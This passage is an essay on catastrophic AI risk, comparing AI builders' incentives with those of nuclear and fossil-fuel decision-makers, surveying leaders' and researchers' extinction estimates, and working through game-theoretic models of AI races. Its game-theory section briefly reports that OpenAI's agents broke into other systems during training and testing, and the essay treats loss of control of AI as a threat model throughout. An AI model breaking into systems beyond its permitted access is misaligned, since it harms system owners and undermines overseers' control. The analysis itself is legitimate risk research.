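The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and ignoring what people want. Haggstrom suspects, without survey data, that ordinary people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on a guess about what risk people would accept.

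Consent matters here because an average may not show who bears the losses. Bostrom lets the risk figure represent the expected share of the population that dies. In the simplest model, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each would therefore count as a slight improvement. Bostrom's later models are more cautious because they give less weight to each extra year in a very long life. But a gamble that is good on average can still be terrible for the people who lose, and in practice a few executives and officials would take it on their behalf.

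### Who is hurt, where and when

A president who attacks another nuclear power can expect retaliation within the hour. The president would almost certainly suffer personal disaster, and hardly any gain could make up for it. An earlier decision to put another hundred missiles on alert, however, may raise the chance of war only slightly, while giving the president a stronger deterrent or the votes of people who want one. Under the decision rule, selfish leaders should therefore avoid starting a nuclear war but may still build arsenals that make one more likely. They also have no selfish reason to consider the people who would starve in countries that took no part.

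Nuclear weapons can hurt other people without endangering the decision-makers. *Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) describes the American Castle Bravo test on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed an uncertain number of people and exposed more than a thousand others to serious radiation. The people harmed had no say in the test, while the officials who approved it were safe in Washington.

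With climate change, the people who decide escape most of the harm because it comes late and is spread over the whole world. Coal plant owners who live to see some of it can afford air conditioning or a house on higher ground. Their own expected loss is close to zero even when they are certain the harm will come.

AI builders' exposure depends on the kind of catastrophe. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the victims might all be in another country, and the company might suffer little beyond lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Losing control of an AI system could kill its builders wherever they lived, as a nuclear war could. But releasing a single model is more like putting missiles on alert than ordering an attack, because the added risk is uncertain and may look small. The harm could follow within days or take decades, so an older builder might not live to see it.

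AI builders could also gain much more from taking the risk. A president gets almost nothing from a nuclear war, and a coal company's owners get money. An AI builder might get a fortune and, if Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, several more centuries of life. Builders who believe this could rationally accept a much greater chance of their own deaths than a president would in a nuclear crisis.

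## Whether the builders believe in the danger

Even builders who are highly exposed to a danger will restrain themselves only if they believe in it. Scientists in the atomic bomb project, the oil industry and the AI companies have all estimated the dangers of their own work, but their organisations responded to the estimates very differently.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. At very high temperatures, atomic nuclei can fuse and release energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the heated air fused fast enough to heat the air around them to the same temperature, the reaction would spread and kill everyone, including the physicists and their families.

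Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, was horrified. He wrote in his memoir that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*).

The physicists could check whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere by comparing how fast hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the reaction dies out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a Los Alamos report. Their assumptions favoured ignition, but they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report came out a year after the first nuclear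 test, so the project must have relied on earlier versions of the calculation when it went ahead.

Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Some 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. His colleagues differed in how sure they were. Hans Bethe was convinced there was no danger. On the drive to the test, Enrico Fermi joked that it would take a miracle to ignite the atmosphere, and put the chance of a miracle at 10 per cent.

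Polborn considers it pure fantasy to bound the risk as precisely as Compton wanted. In any one physical model, the air either ignites or it doesn't, so the uncertainty is whether the physicists have chosen the right model. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation contains a serious error and, if so, a one-in-a-hundred chance that the air ignites. The risk is then at least ten in a million, three times Compton's limit, however reassuring the calculation looks.

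The unexpectedly large Castle Bravo explosion showed that bomb designers could make such errors. They had treated lithium-7, one ingredient of the fuel, as almost inert, but it helped to produce extra neutrons, which made the bomb stronger. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Konopinski and his colleagues, who had left a margin for error, whereas the Bravo designers were making a best guess. But a margin only protects against errors smaller than the margin, and the Bravo designers had overlooked an entire source of neutrons.

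The ignition check is still the best example of builders taking seriously a danger to which they were themselves exposed. The physicists thought of the danger themselves and investigated it in the middle of a war, and at least one leader named a risk that would be too high. Nobody knows whether the project would have stopped, because the calculation never required it to. The physicists also decided for everyone else in the world, who did not know the question had been raised.

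The same fear may have had some effect in Germany, though the evidence is weaker. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't promise that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling over a burning planet. Speer wrote this decades later and thought this fear only contributed to Hitler's decision not to pursue the bomb.

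### What Exxon's scientists expected

Exxon's scientists also estimated the danger of their employer's product, and they were mostly right. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, collected all the global temperature projections they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' published papers from 1977 to 2003, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. They ran a second test that allowed for differences between the carbon dioxide levels the scientists had assumed and the actual ones, because a good climate model can project the wrong temperatures if its users misjudge how much coal and oil people will burn.

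Between 63 and 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C, which matched the projections of independent scientists at the time. Supran and his colleagues also calculated a "skill score", on which 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures won't change. Exxon's projections averaged 72 per cent, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

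In public, ExxonMobil's leaders made the science sound much less certain. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or sheer speculation. By then, the company's own scientists had been making good projections for two decades. The company denies that it misled anyone.

The study shows what the scientists expected, but Raymond's private beliefs are harder to establish. Staff had circulated some of the projections to managers, but a manager could have read them and still chosen to believe the sceptics. Even if Raymond had fully believed the projections, he would have had little selfish reason to change course, because he was sheltered from the harm. Fossil fuel companies also had strong commercial reasons to lobby against climate policy.

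A company's public statements can therefore be a poor guide to what its staff believe. Exxon had an incentive to play down the danger. AI companies have the same incentive, so it is surprising that so many of their leaders have done the opposite.

### What AI leaders have said

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and grades companies on safety, the signatories included the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI also signed. The statement gave no probability of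 extinction and did not commit the signatories to any action, so they gave up little by signing it.

Several of these leaders had been worried for years. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, and a decade later put the chance of AI going badly at 10 to 20 per cent. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once estimated the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI as "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". The quotation appears in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent is for something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which could fall short of extinction.

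Altman's tone has changed more than most. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI in 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged the US Senate to license AI developers. By 2025 he was predicting that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable", and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Later that year, OpenAI still described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic.

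Others play down the danger. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own AI company, called worries about AI's existential threat "complete B.S." in 2024. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described deception by AI systems as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said he worried more about untrustworthy people controlling powerful AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the biggest risk could be missing out, although Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, says the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

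These divisions remained in September 2026. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) compared what prominent people in the field had written and found that every leading voice from the American laboratories except Zuckerberg and LeCun named loss of control as the main risk. Chinese companies say much less, though Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai, signed a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. DeepSeek's founder hardly speaks in public, but Beijing has told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so his silence is weak evidence of what he believes.

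### What AI researchers think

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish in the main AI conferences and journals, the most recent in 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which asked 352 researchers in 2016 about the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

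For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers and worded the question about extinction in several ways. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority gave very high probabilities, which raised the mean. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

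*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published version of the survey, reports that 68 per cent of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of something extremely bad. Most of the researchers who believed in the danger therefore thought it unlikely and expected the future to be good.

The latest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, took place in 2024. More than half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Concern has probably grown since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers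 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

A survey by University College London seems to contradict this picture. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers an open question about what one thing most worried them about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and job losses all came up more often, and 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

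O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's surveys for treating researchers as forecasters and for asking directly about extinction, a subject the organisation behind the surveys cares about. A direct question may well produce higher numbers, because it presents extinction as a serious possibility and people hesitate to answer zero. But the London question can't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who gives it a 10 per cent chance might still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3 per cent also leaves out answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and general safety, which had their own categories. Adding them brings the total to at most 12 per cent.

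Both sets of surveys have low response rates, 15 per cent for Grace's in 2023 and 7.6 per cent for the London one. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, which would push the estimates up. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer before the event was around 50 per cent. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias, but nobody can be sure how well they succeeded.

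The surveys show that many researchers take extinction seriously when asked about it, but not that most of them think about it often. A builder who rarely thinks about a danger is unlikely to give up much to avoid it.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Some critics think that AI leaders' warnings serve their companies. One argument is that the warnings are hype, because calling AI powerful enough to destroy humanity also makes it sound useful enough to buy. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two versions of the same exaggeration.

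On another account, talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made a careful version of this argument on the day the extinction statement came out. They accepted that a future AI might go rogue, but thought that people misusing AI would cause similar harm much sooner. They also noted that the industry leaders who signed the statement were proposing rules that would strengthen their own position. They argued that if the signatories really thought current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the signatories should shut down their data centres at once.

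A stronger accusation is that companies warn of the danger to achieve regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Strict licensing could put a small start-up out of business, but would only be a nuisance for a large company with many lawyers.

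In October 2026 the writer Scott Alexander replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all of these stories are clearly false. He points first to experts who don't work for the big companies. Most of the researchers in Grace's 2024 survey were academics. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions as well.

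Alexander next argues that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. As an ordinary employee of OpenAI in 2017, he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and he hoped to make them cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

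Finally, Alexander thinks the supposed plots would be very stupid, because a company that tells governments its product could kill everyone is inviting them to ban it.

Alexander argues persuasively that the danger is more than a marketing invention. Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon had nothing to gain from promoting companies they had left. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon also said that executives sound more frightened in private than in the press. If their fear were hype, we would expect the opposite. Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang would presumably issue warnings too if doing so were good for business.

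The evidence about the leaders themselves is more mixed. A person who was sincere in 2013 can still choose to warn most loudly in 2026 when it suits the company. Early warnings could also be self-interested. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that in 2015, executives could attract tens of millions of dollars by describing AI as a threat to the world, because a few wealthy donors believed it. Amodei's record from 2013 is therefore better evidence of sincerity than Altman's from 2015. Altman's call for licensing in 2023 fits the theory of regulatory capture, but his opposition to government approval two years later fits it poorly.

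Continuing to build AI isn't proof of insincerity either. The founder in the earlier worked example accepts any risk below 10 per cent without lying about it. Lazar and colleagues are right that the signatories' behaviour would be strange if they expected to die soon, but most signatories probably expected to survive. The leaders who warn about AI most likely mean it, though their warnings sometimes benefit them too. Their employees' fears also appear genuine. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that AI development might speed up so much that people couldn't control the resulting systems.

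People can sincerely warn of a danger without fully taking it in. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract but have not pictured their own families dead. It contrasts them with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Compton's limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere was stricter. Even the low end of Amodei's range is more than thirty thousand times higher than Compton's limit, and he has given that estimate calmly in interviews while running one of the companies that might cause the disaster.

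### Motivated doubt

People tend to doubt conclusions that go against their interests. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of people read the same evidence from a real lawsuit and tried to negotiate a settlement. Each person also guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the injured party guessed much higher than those playing the defendant. When the players learned their roles before reading the evidence, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned them afterwards. Knowing their side changed how people read the evidence, even though they would have earned more by guessing accurately.

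Being personally exposed to a danger doesn't reliably stop people from deceiving themselves about it. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded petrol, insisted that it was safe and gave himself lead poisoning. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. These two cases show that intelligent people can risk their own lives for a belief that suits them, though not how common such self-deception is.

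An AI executive can make this kind of error more easily than Midgley could. Doctors can recognise the symptoms of lead poisoning, and the physicists in 1942 could at least compare two rates of energy flow. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for the risk of losing control of AI. Because reasonable estimates of that risk range from almost zero to more than half, a builder can choose a reassuring one without ignoring any decisive fact.

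Builders who accept the general danger can still have a motive to doubt their own responsibility for it. Musk said in 2025 that he had held back from AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then decided that it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather take part than watch. His reasoning may be correct, since his rivals would hardly have stopped, but someone who wanted to build AI would also want it to be true.

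There is some evidence that a company salary does not make ordinary researchers much less willing to see the danger. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk as their main worry was about the same in industry as in universities. But this is a crude test, because few people in either group gave that answer, and a researcher in industry may work on something far less dangerous than a frontier model.

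### Who chooses to build

Builders as a group can underestimate a danger even if each of them is honest. Suppose five equally capable teams estimate the chance that a new system will cause a catastrophe. Their estimates are 1, 4, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, which average to the true risk of 10 per cent. Each team will build the system if it thinks the risk is below 5 per cent, so two teams go ahead. Their average estimate is 2.5 per cent, a quarter of the true risk. The other three teams stay out, but this does not prevent the system from being built. The more teams there are, the more likely it is that at least one will make a very low estimate by chance.

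*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a similar process at the start of the industry. In 2015, some people already thought that controlling a superintelligence might be as difficult as launching a rocket, but none of them founded OpenAI. The same process continues when worried employees leave. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI before founding a non-profit organisation, later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at "50/50". Kokotajlo's estimate is about 80 per cent. Each departure leaves the remaining staff slightly more optimistic on average, without anyone changing their mind.

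But concern about AI also attracts people to AI companies. Amodei had worried about superintelligence for years before he co-founded Anthropic, and Coxon joined the company because of its reputation for safety. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told The Jerusalem Post that the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). So frontier companies don't select only people who think AI is safe.

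They may instead select people who think AI is dangerous in general but less dangerous in their own hands. A founder can believe that AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and that a careful company would lower it to 15 per cent. Given those beliefs, founding the company looks like a duty. If several founders each think that theirs is the careful company, at least some are wrong, and each has added another competitor.

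## When a shared danger fails to hold rivals back

Real builders have rivals, and each builder's best choice depends partly on what the others do. Economists study such choices with game theory. Several have modelled a race to build dangerous AI, and they disagree about whether a shared danger can stop it. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how each extra racer changes the risk, as a small game can show.

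### A game with two builders

Suppose two companies can each race to build a powerful AI or hold back until it is safe. For each of them, winning is worth 100, losing but staying alive is worth 40, and death is worth 0. If both hold back, nobody dies and each has an even chance of winning, so the expected value for each is 70. If only one races, it wins unless its AI kills everyone. Each company that races adds an independent probability p of killing everyone.

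| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 70 | 40(1 − p) |
| Race | 100(1 − p) | 70(1 − p)² |

If the rival holds back, racing is better than holding back when 100(1 − p) is more than 70, which means that p is below 0.30. If the rival races, a company that also races has an even chance of winning, but both systems have to turn out safe. Racing is still better than holding back if p is below three-sevenths, or about 0.43.

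The game therefore has three regimes:

- **Racing always pays** if the risk is below 0.30. Both companies race, although both would be better off if neither did. At a risk of 10 per cent, each expects 56.7 from the race instead of 70. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- **Each does what the other does** if the risk is between 0.30 and 0.43. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate.
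- **Holding back always pays** if the risk is above 0.43, even for a company whose rival is racing.

In a stag hunt, a company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. When the risk is 31 per cent, the company should hold back only if it puts that likelihood at 85 per cent or more. When the risk is 40 per cent, the threshold falls to 11 per cent, because racing alone is much less attractive.

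These limits also depend on how bad losing is. If losing alive were worth 80 instead of 40, racing would never be the better choice at a risk above about 11 per cent. If losing were as bad as death, racing would be the better choice against a rival that also races, at any risk short of certainty. A government that expects to be destroyed if its rival wins will therefore be very hard to frighten out of racing.

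### When a second racer adds no risk

Now suppose the risk is p whether one company races or both do, perhaps because only the first system finished can cause a catastrophe. If its rival races, a company can expect 70(1 − p) from racing and 40(1 − p) from holding back. Both values shrink by the same factor, so racing is better at any risk below 100 per cent. Even at a risk of 90 per cent, the company can expect 7 from racing and 4 from holding back.

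The risk drops out of the company's comparison only if the rival is already racing. If the rival holds back, the company still compares 100(1 − p) with 70, so it should hold back too if the risk, p, is above 0.30. Mutual restraint can therefore last when the risk is that high, but if each side expects the other to keep racing, no level of risk gives either a reason to stop.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a similar game to argue that the United States and China could agree not to build superintelligence. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom reaches 10 per cent. If doom is 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent chance is enough. Neither side would then want to break the agreement, but each would still need assurance that the other was keeping it. In the comments, the author adds that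 if the loser's AI could also cause doom, pausing would be the only stable choice at high risk, as in the version of the game where each racer adds its own risk.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who decide when to deploy an AI that gives nearly everything to whoever deploys first. A catastrophe would harm both players equally no matter who caused it, so the harm cancels out when each compares deploying with waiting. Tan finds a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it on average. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

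The two-company game shows how this can happen. If death is worth −100 instead of 0, a race has a negative expected value for both companies at any risk above 41 per cent. If death is worth −1,000, that threshold falls to 6.5 per cent. In both cases each company still prefers racing to letting the other win, so they race at an expected loss over a wider range of risks.

But a worse catastrophe also makes mutual restraint easier to maintain. If death is valued at −100, a company gains by breaking a mutual pause only if the risk is below 15 per cent, and at −1,000 only if it is below 3 per cent. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found cooperation to be stable when the expected loss from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and take the rival's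 acceleration for granted.

For the same reason, Tan predicts that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, won't slow the race. That prediction is too strong for the real world. A disaster might change nothing if it only made both governments more frightened, but it could move them from a race to a pause if it made each expect the other to stop.

A second racer also probably adds some risk. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems during training and testing, and a company in second place could have such an accident too. The assumption that it adds none is more plausible if the first superintelligence would immediately take control of everything, because later systems would then hardly matter. In the two-company game, a company whose rival is racing should race too if its own system would add a risk of less than 43 per cent to the rival's, however dangerous the rival's system is.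 Most builders probably think their own system would add far less.

### Cutting corners on safety

Builders can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an early model of an AI race. Eight years later, Carl Shulman argued that endangered governments would probably show restraint.

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the disaster therefore harms all the competitors equally. The teams still choose less safety in order to win, even though none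 of them would escape the disaster.

How far teams cut corners depends on their "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win by choosing a level just below 0.5. With an enmity of 1, it will gain from this because a 50 per cent chance of success is better than certain defeat. The leader can avoid being undercut only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, where the second team would have to abandon all precautions to win. The leader's AI then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 without being undercut.

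When teams' capabilities range from 0 to 2, differences in skill can matter more than differences in caution. For this range, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
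| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity between teams makes the race less dangerous, as does having fewer teams in most cases. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind can't be careful without risking its lead. The researchers suggest that rivals could reduce the danger by building trust or merging their projects.

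The number of competitors also matters in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

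When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that dropped out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Tan's reasoning is similar. This incentive to keep racing also gives AI executives a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind every competitor.

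In this model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI, but the risk of disaster falls when there are few firms and rises when there are many. A government that restricted computing power without considering the number of competitors could therefore make the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms, or adding a cautious public project, can help under some conditions.

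### Rivals that watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and can't react to each other. Real companies can speed up or slow down in response to their rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. AI is harmless as long as safety research keeps up with it. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The firms can avoid this risk by "pacing", meaning advancing no faster than safety research.

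Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow about 5 percentage points faster per year. A firm that slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races gives up about 10 points of growth. If the yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe level is constant, their equations give these results:

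- Below 5 per cent, the firms race.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not.

If safety research moved at 90 per cent of full speed, these limits would fall to 1 and 2 per cent, because the firms would give up less growth by waiting for it.

Both companies in the two-company game regret the race, but in the low-risk case, firms that start level at the edge of safety earn more if both race than if both pace. They would therefore have no reason to sign a pact. They race because they count only their own lost profits. The rest of the world may still want them to stop, and only outsiders could slow them.

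The firms also have to start pacing early enough. If AI is already far ahead of safety research, the leading firm may keep racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave both firms in danger in the meantime.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its internal models for six months, it can race for that long before its rival notices. In the example with safety research at half speed, the cheating firm would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, pacing can therefore last only if detection is quick enough, while at high enough risk it can last however long detection takes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working at the companies could reveal progress sooner.

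In *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing about rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous because teams that learn of a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. When firms can respond to each other over time, the same knowledge can help prevent a race, because each firm can threaten to race if the other does. AI companies release new models every few months and can change their plans, so the case for openness fits them better. Openness could still do harm near the end of a race, when a company may have time for only one more decision.

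Openness can either help or hinder restraint when rivals distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop only once, permanently, and that suspect each other of being irrational types who will never stop. When firms learn of each other's decisions faster, each has more reason to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But each also loses less by continuing until it sees its rival stop, so a plan to stop at the same time can fail.

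In one numerical example, each firm gives the other about an 8 per cent chance of being rational, and the race would end in disaster after one period on average. The firms can stop together if news about the other takes three periods to arrive, but not if it takes one. If it takes half a period, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first. When trust is limited, a small improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm, though a large enough one would help.

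The heads of two AI companies have said, in effect, that each would do what the others do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Executives risk little by saying this, so their answers are only modest evidence of what they would do.

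A company that is behind may be the hardest to restrain. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so their taste for risk did not fully explain their choices. The players weren't risking their lives, which limits what we can infer from the experiment about races that risk extinction.

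### How much does competition speed up AI?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan models a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI development and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Going slower allows more time for safety research, whose findings also protect later models.

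The common rule sets the same research share for every company, at the level that maximises their total payoff.

| Scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

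Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept the delay. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points makes up for receiving the profits a month later. When three companies decide separately, each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so the necessary reduction rises to 0.75 points. The contest to be first raises it further, to 8.3 points.

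The contest is therefore by far the larger obstacle to accepting one more month of delay. Its share of the whole difference in catastrophe risk depends on whether it is removed first or second. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies first have to count all the danger they add, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, since a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to winning.

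In this model, one company can't do much alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of their computing power that they use for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, and that reduction is 27 per cent of what the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments, since they find that a credible promise by one firm to go slower can leave every firm better off. The two results are compatible, because a fall of 18 percentage points would be well worth having but would still leave a 57 per cent chance of catastrophe.

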